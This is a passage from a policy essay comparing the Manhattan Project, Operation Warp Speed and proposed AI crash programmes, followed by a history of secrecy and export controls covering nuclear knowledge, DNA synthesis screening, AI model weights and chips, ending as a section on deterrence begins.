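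### How the Manhattan Project bought speed

The American effort was small and slow for its first three years, spending about $15 million in total. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, the government physicist in charge, received a British report showing that a bomb was feasible and filed it without showing it to his scientists. According to Ord, the British did not find out why nobody had replied until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on their programme, visited.

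In September 1942 the army put General Leslie Groves in charge. He controlled the money, sites and contractors, and had a priority rating of AA-1, one of the grades above the devalued A-1. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. When the project couldn't get enough copper for its magnets, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury.

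Every bomb needed fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, which makes it very hard to separate. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and chemists can extract it. Scientists knew of several ways to produce fissile material, none of which had worked on a large scale, and the project tried them in parallel. The cost shares below are from Ord.

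| Route | How it works | Share of cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passes through porous barriers, the lighter atoms slightly faster | 26% | Did most of the work |
| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bend the paths of lighter and heavier atoms differently | 24% | Easiest to get working, dearest to run |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter atoms drift towards heat | 1% | Useful only as a first stage |
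| Centrifuge | Spinning gas throws heavier atoms outwards | Small | Abandoned, then made to work after the war |
| Plutonium | Reactors convert uranium-238 | 20% | Worked, but needed a new kind of bomb |

If each of *n* routes has a chance *p* of working in time, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 50 per cent, three routes give an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one works. Parallel work helps less when every team makes the same mistaken assumption. The wartime engineers kept adjusting a poor basic centrifuge design instead of rethinking it, though the centrifuge eventually became about fifty times more efficient than the other methods.

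Groves also started building before the scientists had finished. Crews were putting up the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, while chemists were still looking for a barrier that the corrosive gas wouldn't ruin. In 1944 Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor contained an impurity that would make a simple gun-type bomb fizzle. The laboratory had to switch to implosion, which crushes a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives. Ord suspects that the Americans might have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen the problem. Plutonium gave them more bombs than uranium did, for about a third of the money.

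The first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, stalled soon after it started in September 1944 because fission was producing a gas that absorbed neutrons. Engineers at DuPont, which built the reactor, had cautiously left room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for. That extra room allowed the reactor to recover and saved time, even on such a rushed project.

By August 1945 the American programme had cost $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in 2016 money. That was three-quarters of one per cent of a year's national output, or nine days of American war spending. Employment peaked at just over 125,000 in June 1944. About two-thirds of the money went on construction and only 8 per cent on scientific work. Ord distinguishes "insight", which a few very able people supply, from "grind", which money and labour can buy. The project could buy as much grind as it needed,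 but top scientists were scarce, and many of those it had were refugees from Hitler.

### The race against Germany

Many of the scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon and that the best reply was the threat of a similar one. The fear was reasonable. Germany had started a secret project in April 1939 and understood the value of plutonium by July 1940. In April 1942 its physicists got a test reactor to produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did.

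That year, however, German officials decided against a large programme, and a few small groups continued reactor experiments until the war ended. Historians disagree about why. Ord points to the loss of scientists, a bad measurement of graphite, and the physicists' failure to ask for more. Mark Walker thinks officials sensibly judged that a bomb would come too late for the war. Thomas Powers argues that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, deliberately held the work back, while Paul Lawrence Rose argues that Heisenberg misunderstood how a bomb would work.

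The Allies did surprisingly little to find out how far Germany's nuclear work had progressed. Ord calls their lack of spying a puzzle, given how hard they worked to sabotage Germany's supply of heavy water. By early 1944 British intelligence believed the German work was small, but Groves wanted stronger proof. Ignorance made the race more dangerous. After the first American reactor ran in late 1942, some scientists feared that Germany had been running one for years and might use its waste to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 they were working out which radioactive substances would be best for poisoning food, so that the United States could do the same. They stopped when further analysis suggested Germany was unlikely to try.

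In November 1944 an American intelligence mission, whose chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, heard the news from the head of his team and left by the end of the year. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. In 1985 he wrote that he thought his colleagues had stayed because they were curious about the science, hoped to save American lives, or feared for their careers. Many of them didn't know what the papers showed, because the mission was secret. But they all knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and work on the bomb sped up after that.

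Germany was never the planners' only target. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. Ord judges that racing Germany was reasonable on the evidence of the time, and for 1942 that seems right. But nobody had the job of checking whether the reason for racing still held, and that is hard to defend. By 1945 the money already spent had become a reason to continue. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leó Szilárd that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

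### The Franck Report and the petition

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, finished a report opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They expected other countries to build bombs within a few years, however much the United States kept secret. They thought an unannounced attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

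The report came too late and went to people who had other priorities. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note to the report complaining that Franck's group had ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save. He also sat on the committee's scientific panel with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the panel reported that it could find no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials worried that a dud would encourage Japan to fight on, and they expected to have only two bombs by early August.

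Szilárd, who had signed the Franck Report, then wrote a petition to President Truman. It was dated 17 July, the day after the first test, and had 70 signatures, including his own. The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. They also asked him to weigh the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. Ord says it passed through Byrnes, and blames him. Most accounts say instead that it went through the army, and that Groves held it until 1 August and then sent it to the War Department while Truman was away at the Potsdam conference. The order to attack had gone out on 25 July.

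Historians still disagree about why the United States used the atomic bomb. Ord says the main reason was to avoid an invasion, and he lists impressing the Soviet Union among the "less noble" reasons. Gar Alperovitz considers the Soviet motive the most important. Barton Bernstein found that military planners in 1945 expected far fewer American deaths in an invasion than officials later claimed. The scientists have little influence in any of these accounts. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush, his science adviser, told the scientists to stay out of it. Ord thinks excluding them was a serious mistake because they had thought much harder about the consequences than the politicians had.

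### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists to study bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He asked whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, and that they soon became convinced it could not happen.

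The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation carries it away. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a version in August 1946, a year after the first test, in report LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed rates that were almost certainly too high. Even with those rates, they wrote, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", a line quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

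The margin, or safety factor, was the energy losses divided by the energy gains. It shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium.

The three authors still saw a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and the experiments were lacking. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes these caveats but finds the argument convincing. Its author doubts a popular story that the scientists put the risk at three in a million, because it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. Livermore physicists ruled out the danger for both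 air and oceans in 1979.

Oppenheimer told Compton about the problem in 1942. Robert Serber, another theorist, recalled that Compton talked about it and that it got into a document sent to Washington, so officials kept asking about it. Daniel Ellsberg, who later worked on American nuclear war plans, found no evidence that the scientists ever put the question to the civilian leaders who might have said no. Both accounts could be right if the officials who asked were military.

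The physicists deserve credit for stopping to check, and in 1942 they got the right answer, but the check was weak given the stakes. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the people checking wanted the bomb. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently and a "red team" could have argued against proceeding. He adds that in 1954 the same laboratory misjudged a reaction in one of its hydrogen bombs, which exploded with three times the predicted force.

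### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get COVID-19 vaccines quickly. Like Groves, its managers pursued several approaches at once. They chose six vaccine candidates, two from each of three technologies: messenger RNA, a harmless virus that carries a gene, and a manufactured protein. They also paid firms to build production lines and fill vials before the trials had finished. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion, according to GAO.

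Regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, seven months after the programme began and eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. They authorised Moderna's a week later. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 8 people given the vaccine fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 given a placebo. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, the figures were 11 and 185.

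Other candidates did less well. Sanofi had to reformulate its vaccine after an error with the dose, and American regulators never authorised AstraZeneca's. The programme also missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, when firms had released about 64 million. Only part of the speed was due to the programme. Both successful vaccines depended on years of earlier research, and Pfizer took no federal money for development, though it had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year. The figure comes from a model and includes vaccines that Warp Speed didn't pay for, but even a small share of it would justify the programme's cost.

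Manufacturing a vaccine before its trial ended put only money at risk, because a firm could throw the vials away if the trial failed. The managers did not skip the large trials, and an outside regulator decided when the evidence was good enough. In October 2020 the regulator asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose, despite objections from the White House, which wanted a vaccine before the November election.

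Pursuing several routes at once is less attractive when each can cause its own disaster, because adding routes raises the chance of at least one accident as well as the chance of at least one success. Suppose one laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen. With three such laboratories, the chance of at least one release is nearly 3 per cent.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

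In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence before China. It defined this as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the highest priority rating for what they needed.

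The argument for a crash programme is strongest if somebody will build the technology anyway. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that, without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. It also suggests that a pause in AI might have the same effect. A government programme could also bring rival companies under one set of security and safety rules, which they would struggle to agree on by themselves.

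But the commission offered little evidence that China was running a crash programme of this kind. If China isn't, an American programme might prompt it to start one. According to Ord, signs of the American project slightly accelerated the German one. Hatz reports a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, safety research can raise the risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

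AI companies are also spending heavily on the "grind" of chips and data centres, so federal money would add less speed than it did in 1942. AI accidents may also be harder to rule out. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a passage excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, think nuclear accidents are probably easier to manage because a bomb is not an adaptive, intelligent system. Bethe could answer Teller's question in 1942 with physics that everybody accepted, but researchers have no theory that good for predicting what a much more capable AI system will do.

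President Trump's Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, differs in kind from the Manhattan Project, though the two are often compared. The Department of Energy is connecting government data, supercomputers, laboratory instruments and AI models into one research platform. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission* describes the aim as doubling the productivity of American research within ten years, in fields from fusion to critical minerals. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

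About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The share of national output spent on the Manhattan Project would be over $200 billion today. Groves, who ran it, could move money and people as he liked, whereas Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, has to persuade agencies, companies and Congress. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and in November 2026 a draft Senate bill offered at most $468 million for Genesis-related work. Gil admits that money limits the programme. He has also had to deny reports that his office diverts other research funds to the programme (Zhang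 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* reports that, as part of the work from the start, Genesis teams simulate AI-driven cyberattacks to test their own defences. These tests protect the platform and its data, but they don't settle whether the AI systems are safe to rely on. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), Gil acknowledges that many people in AI worry about scaling these systems quickly, and expects advances in fusion or quantum computing to win them over. Such advances would show that the systems are useful, which the critics don't dispute.

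### Crash programmes for defence

Other proposals would spend the money on protection. In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American group led by former politicians, called for an "Apollo Program" to produce vaccines, tests and better protective equipment before the next pandemic. In 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in which rival companies would work together and test dangerous systems on isolated computers.

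The biodefence proposal suits the method well. Researchers can try several vaccines or air-cleaning systems at once, trials can show which ones work, and a failure mostly wastes money. They would still need to handle any live pathogens carefully. Rewriting vulnerable software is another good candidate, since it takes a lot of labour and programmers can test the result.

AI safety is harder because nobody has agreed what success would look like. A crash programme could pay for computing power and several lines of research, and it might speed up work that needs labour more than new ideas. It can't guarantee insights by a deadline, and some of the results may make AI more capable as well as safer. Waiting is no better, though. Ord infers from how quickly atomic secrets leaked that a leading AI project would have little time before rivals caught up, so safety research has to happen alongside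 development.

A government that funds such a programme should therefore fund early the tests that a system must pass, and give an outside body the power to reject it. Under Warp Speed, a regulator could refuse a vaccine however much the government had already spent on it. Groves's scientists could speed up the bomb's development, but they had no comparable way to stop its use once their original reason for building it had gone.

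## Can dangerous knowledge and materials be kept from spreading?

A country that develops a dangerous technology usually wants to stop others from copying it. It can hide the knowledge or withhold the materials and machines others would need. The United States tried both with the atomic bomb, though a few physicists had begun hiding the knowledge before any government asked them to.

### Szilárd's campaign, 1939–40

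The physicist Leó Szilárd took out a secret British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. In such a reaction, a neutron makes a nucleus release two or more neutrons, each of which can do the same to another nucleus. Szilárd didn't know which element would do this until January 1939, when he heard that neutrons could split uranium. Nobody yet knew how many neutrons each split released, and he wanted physicists to keep the answer from Germany.

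The historian Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilárd tried to persuade other physicists to keep fission research secret. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, answered his first request with "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed that a cautious scientist should play the idea down, whereas Szilárd thought caution meant assuming that it would work. Szilárd also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later cable a proposal for secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

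The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilárd and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. At the end of March, Szilárd's group proposed a wider plan to other laboratories. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to record who made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted it could work.

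Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact in early April. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues expected somebody to break the pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose funding for research on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. They thought the secret was already out, because an American press release had described the French discovery and wrongly credited it to the Washington group.

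On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German scientists wrote to their government, and Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* dates the first meeting of Germany's "Uranium Club" to 29 April. The paper also prompted official research in Britain and perhaps in the Soviet Union. If the French had agreed to the pact not to publish, it would have had to hold for only about five months, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once the war began.

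American journals kept publishing, and the government's uranium committee left censorship to the physicists. Szilárd withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. He suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication, since they had not yet built reputations. That spring Louis Turner, at Princeton, delayed a paper that suggested a route to plutonium. But in June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection to bombs.

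The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a proper review system. Journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee, which passed the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised the authors later publication with the original date. Within weeks, the physicists had stopped the publication of sensitive American work on fission without government help.

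### Did the silence slow Germany?

Katja Grace studied Szilárd's campaign on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked. She thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) also records the historian's view that the campaign's main legacy was institutional. Breit's kind of review became civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, military secrecy. The people who built the system expected it to be temporary.

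Secrecy most plausibly made a difference in 1940, when Fermi withheld his finding that carbon would work as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilárd had suggested keeping it quiet, and Fermi lost his temper with him before doing so. Weart thinks publication might have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly ruled out carbon and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce.

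Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the old measurements with modern data. They found that the chance of a nucleus capturing a neutron, measured in millibarns, was 7.7 for the German graphite, 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon. Walther Bothe, who made the German measurement, had reported 9.2, which was somewhat high, but the graphite really was too contaminated with boron to be practical. American manufacturers had an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany's imports of American coke stopped in January 1940.

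This weakens the story, which Ord repeats, that a bad measurement held Germany back. Fermi's result might still have encouraged the Germans to look for cleaner graphite, but they would have needed the coke to make it.

### Spies, silence and uranium

The Manhattan Project kept its work from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, as OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) recounts. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, began passing on atomic research in 1941 and later sent details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, and his material helped to confirm what Fuchs had sent. Neither knew that the other was spying. Both volunteered because they were communists, so there were no bribes to trace. General Groves's officers listened to telephone calls and read letters, yet they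 caught no spy at Los Alamos, according to Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*

Secrecy could itself alert other countries to weapons research. By 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, and Linda Hall Library reports that he found none from the previous two years. He concluded that other countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The effect of his letter is uncertain. The British report that Lyman Briggs filed away in Washington had already reached Moscow in October 1941, and Soviet officials had not acted on it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway links Stalin's September 1942 order for a research project to information about German work.

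OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. In 1950, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission put the figure at one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Information from the spy Klaus Fuchs spared Soviet scientists many dead ends, and they copied the American plutonium design for their first test in August 1949. American experts had expected that test almost four years later, as Houghton (2013) notes in *The Principal Uncertainty*. Spying explains less than half of their error. They had also underestimated Soviet physicists. In 1941, two of those physicists used a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material.

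Finding uranium was a bigger problem for the Soviet Union than it had been for the Americans. In August 1945 Soviet scientists didn't know where they would get enough. They found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which their director estimated saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. Groves tried to buy up the world's ore and claimed in December 1945 to control about 90 per cent of the supply, but he underestimated how common uranium was. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked in the Soviet programme, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it, an effort few countries could have made.

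### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a large body of knowledge secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Officials normally have to decide that a document is secret, but under this act a nuclear idea is "born secret", even if a private citizen comes up with it.

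The government tested the rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had used public documents, interviews and factory tours. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he barred publication in March because he feared that it might help another country build a bomb. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

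An earlier experiment suggests that such a rule can hide little. Starting in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb from open literature. In less than three years they produced a design that the laboratory thought credible, though they didn't have to make the plutonium.

### CoCom and the control of machines

In 1949 the United States and its allies formed CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members were most of the NATO countries and, later, Japan and Australia. They met in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. A member usually needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish members, so each government enforced the lists at home.

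The best-known leak came in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Soviet shipyard large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and described them on the export papers as a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computer controls. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines were in use. Soviet intelligence also ran a large operation to collect Western technology, which the KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov revealed to France in 1981.

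Even so, the Soviet Union stayed years behind in computers and microelectronics. It copied IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and brought out its first versions in the early 1970s. A stolen computer was useful, but Soviet factories struggled to make reliable copies in quantity. CoCom's controls explain only part of the lag, because central planning also discouraged innovation. A panel of the US National Academies estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985.

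### Why a file is harder to guard than a factory

The genome of the 1918 influenza virus has about 13,500 letters, enough to fill a few printed pages. An AI model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. But training such a model may take tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town uses.

Stolen chips and stolen files also have different consequences. Suppose guards stop 99 per cent of attempted thefts, and thieves make a hundred attempts. If each attempt is on a single chip, the thieves end up with about one chip, which is almost useless for training a large model. If every attempt is on the same file, a single success gives them the whole file, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

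Stolen information is useless to someone who lacks the means to use it. In the mid-1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which then needed roughly a decade to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Similarly, someone with a virus's genome still needs DNA and laboratory skill to make the virus, and someone with an AI model's weights still needs chips to run them.

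### Pathogen sequences and DNA orders

It is too late to hide the genomes of many dangerous viruses. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s and finished publishing the 1918 influenza genome in 2005. There are good reasons to publish genomes. Vaccine makers, for example, could start work on COVID-19 vaccines as soon as they had the virus's genome.

New results are easier to hold back, but scientists disagree about when to do so. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full.

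DNA suppliers offer a later point of control. In synthesis screening, a company compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new policy. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would make screening compulsory.

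Screening of DNA orders catches careless buyers more reliably than clever ones. In a test arranged with the FBI, researchers at MIT sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The suppliers' association objected that the orders came from a legitimate organisation, which is true and may have made suppliers more willing to ship. In 2025 Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the software makers updated their programs, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

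The Microsoft team also gave its most sensitive data to an independent organisation that vets anyone who asks for it. This is close to Breit's system of 1940 and has the same advantage over withholding the results entirely, because people working on defences can still see them. The weak points in screening are suppliers that don't do it and desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

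### Model weights and chips

Companies can keep model weights private, but early attempts to share them with only selected people went badly. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online within about a week. Many developers now publish weights on purpose. A rival can also imitate a private model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this.

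The Biden administration issued the first American export control on the weights of the most powerful closed AI models in January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply. Even perfect security would only delay the spread of these models' capabilities until competitors caught up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models.

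Washington has put more effort into chips. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with slightly weaker chips that complied, and the government tightened the rules a year later. It has since loosened them. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for it case by case.

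The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies without stopping them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, rather than money, was his company's problem. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, reached roughly the 7-nanometre generation four or five years after TSMC of Taiwan. Some of that gap is older than the controls, but the controls make it harder to close because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. CoCom usually had to supervise more suppliers.

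The controls have many gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. DeepSeek trained a strong model on about 2,000 of the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. The controls also give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese manufacturers, which may shorten the delay that the controls create.

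### What secrecy costs

Secrecy caused a safety problem inside the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge plant did not know what their uranium was for, so they did not know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. The workers could not make the plant safe until the army let Feynman explain the danger to them.

Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, wrote to Truman in September 1945 that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from the Russians "without also keeping them from the major portion of American scientists" (quoted in Grace's interview). He expected that under a closed system, Soviet spies would benefit from American research while Americans learned little in return. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue, in Hatz's summary, that secrecy can damage deliberation inside a government and undermine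 the trust that cooperation needs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

Delay is worth these drawbacks if people use the time to reduce the danger. A few months can be enough to fix screening software or warn the owners of vulnerable computers. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but Holloway finds that Washington and Moscow hardly discussed it with each other for most of the first year.

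AI companies face the same choice when outsiders want to test their models. Some safety research requires access to the model weights, and inspectors can't judge a danger that a company is allowed to hide from them. A company can give researchers and inspectors access on its own premises without publishing the weights. Controls on chips do less harm of this kind, because a government can publish the rules and let scientists read whatever they like. But they cause resentment in the countries they exclude, as controls on nuclear technology did.

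### How long can each be held back?

The periods below are rough judgements based on these cases. They assume that a capable state is doing the copying, except for DNA orders, where screening mainly targets individuals and small groups.

| Item | How long | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that something is possible | Months | Other scientists find it, or notice the silence |
| Detailed designs and methods | One to three years | Spies and independent work |
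| A published genome | No time at all | Copies already exist |
| Weights of a leading AI model | Months, perhaps a year | Theft, imitation or a rival's release |
| DNA from commercial suppliers | Years, if nearly all suppliers screen | Disguised orders and desktop machines |
| Advanced AI chips in large numbers | Several years | Smuggling, renting and home production |
| Enriched uranium or plutonium | A decade or more | A state willing to build the plants |

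Fissile material has stayed scarce partly because governments added inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty to their export controls. Chips lose their value much faster than fissile material. Plutonium from 1945 would still work in a bomb, but a chip that an exporter withholds today may be ordinary in five years. Better software also lets developers do more with fewer chips, so governments have to keep revising their limits on chips rather than expect one rule to last as long as the controls on uranium have.

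## Would nuclear deterrence work for other technologies?

Secrecy only delayed the Soviet bomb. From 1949, the United States faced a nuclear-armed enemy and relied on deterrence. Strategists now ask whether threats could also stop someone from releasing an engineered pathogen or racing to build an AI that would let one country dominate the rest.

### What a threat needs

The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the defender can find out who attacked. The attacker must also believe that the defender can and will retaliate, and must have something to lose that matters to them, such as their cities or their government. Both sides must understand which actions would trigger retaliation.

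A simple inequality covers much of this. Let G be what the attacker expects to gain, C the cost of the punishment, and p the chance that the defender identifies him and carries out the threat. A rational attacker holds back when

p × C > G

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if he were punished for it. Satellites and radar can trace a missile to the country that launched it, so the probability of punishment might be 0.95. His expected loss is then 95, and he does not attack. If he secretly releases a pathogen instead, the probability might be only 0.05. His expected loss falls to 5, which is less than the 10 he would gain.

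| Case | p | C | p × C | G | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile attack | 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 10 | Yes |
| Covert release | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Covert release, better detective work | 0.15 | 100 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Covert release, heavier punishment | 0.05 | 300 | 15 | 10 | Yes, if he believes it |
| Covert release, population protected | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

A defender can threaten any punishment, but the threat is less likely to deter if it is so terrible that nobody expects him to carry it out. Protecting the population deters by reducing what the attacker can achieve. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the same two options: convincing the attacker that he will probably fail, or that the consequences will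 be unacceptable even if he succeeds.

Real leaders have to guess all of these numbers and may guess badly, but the inequality is still useful for seeing which ones a policy changes.

### The force that survives

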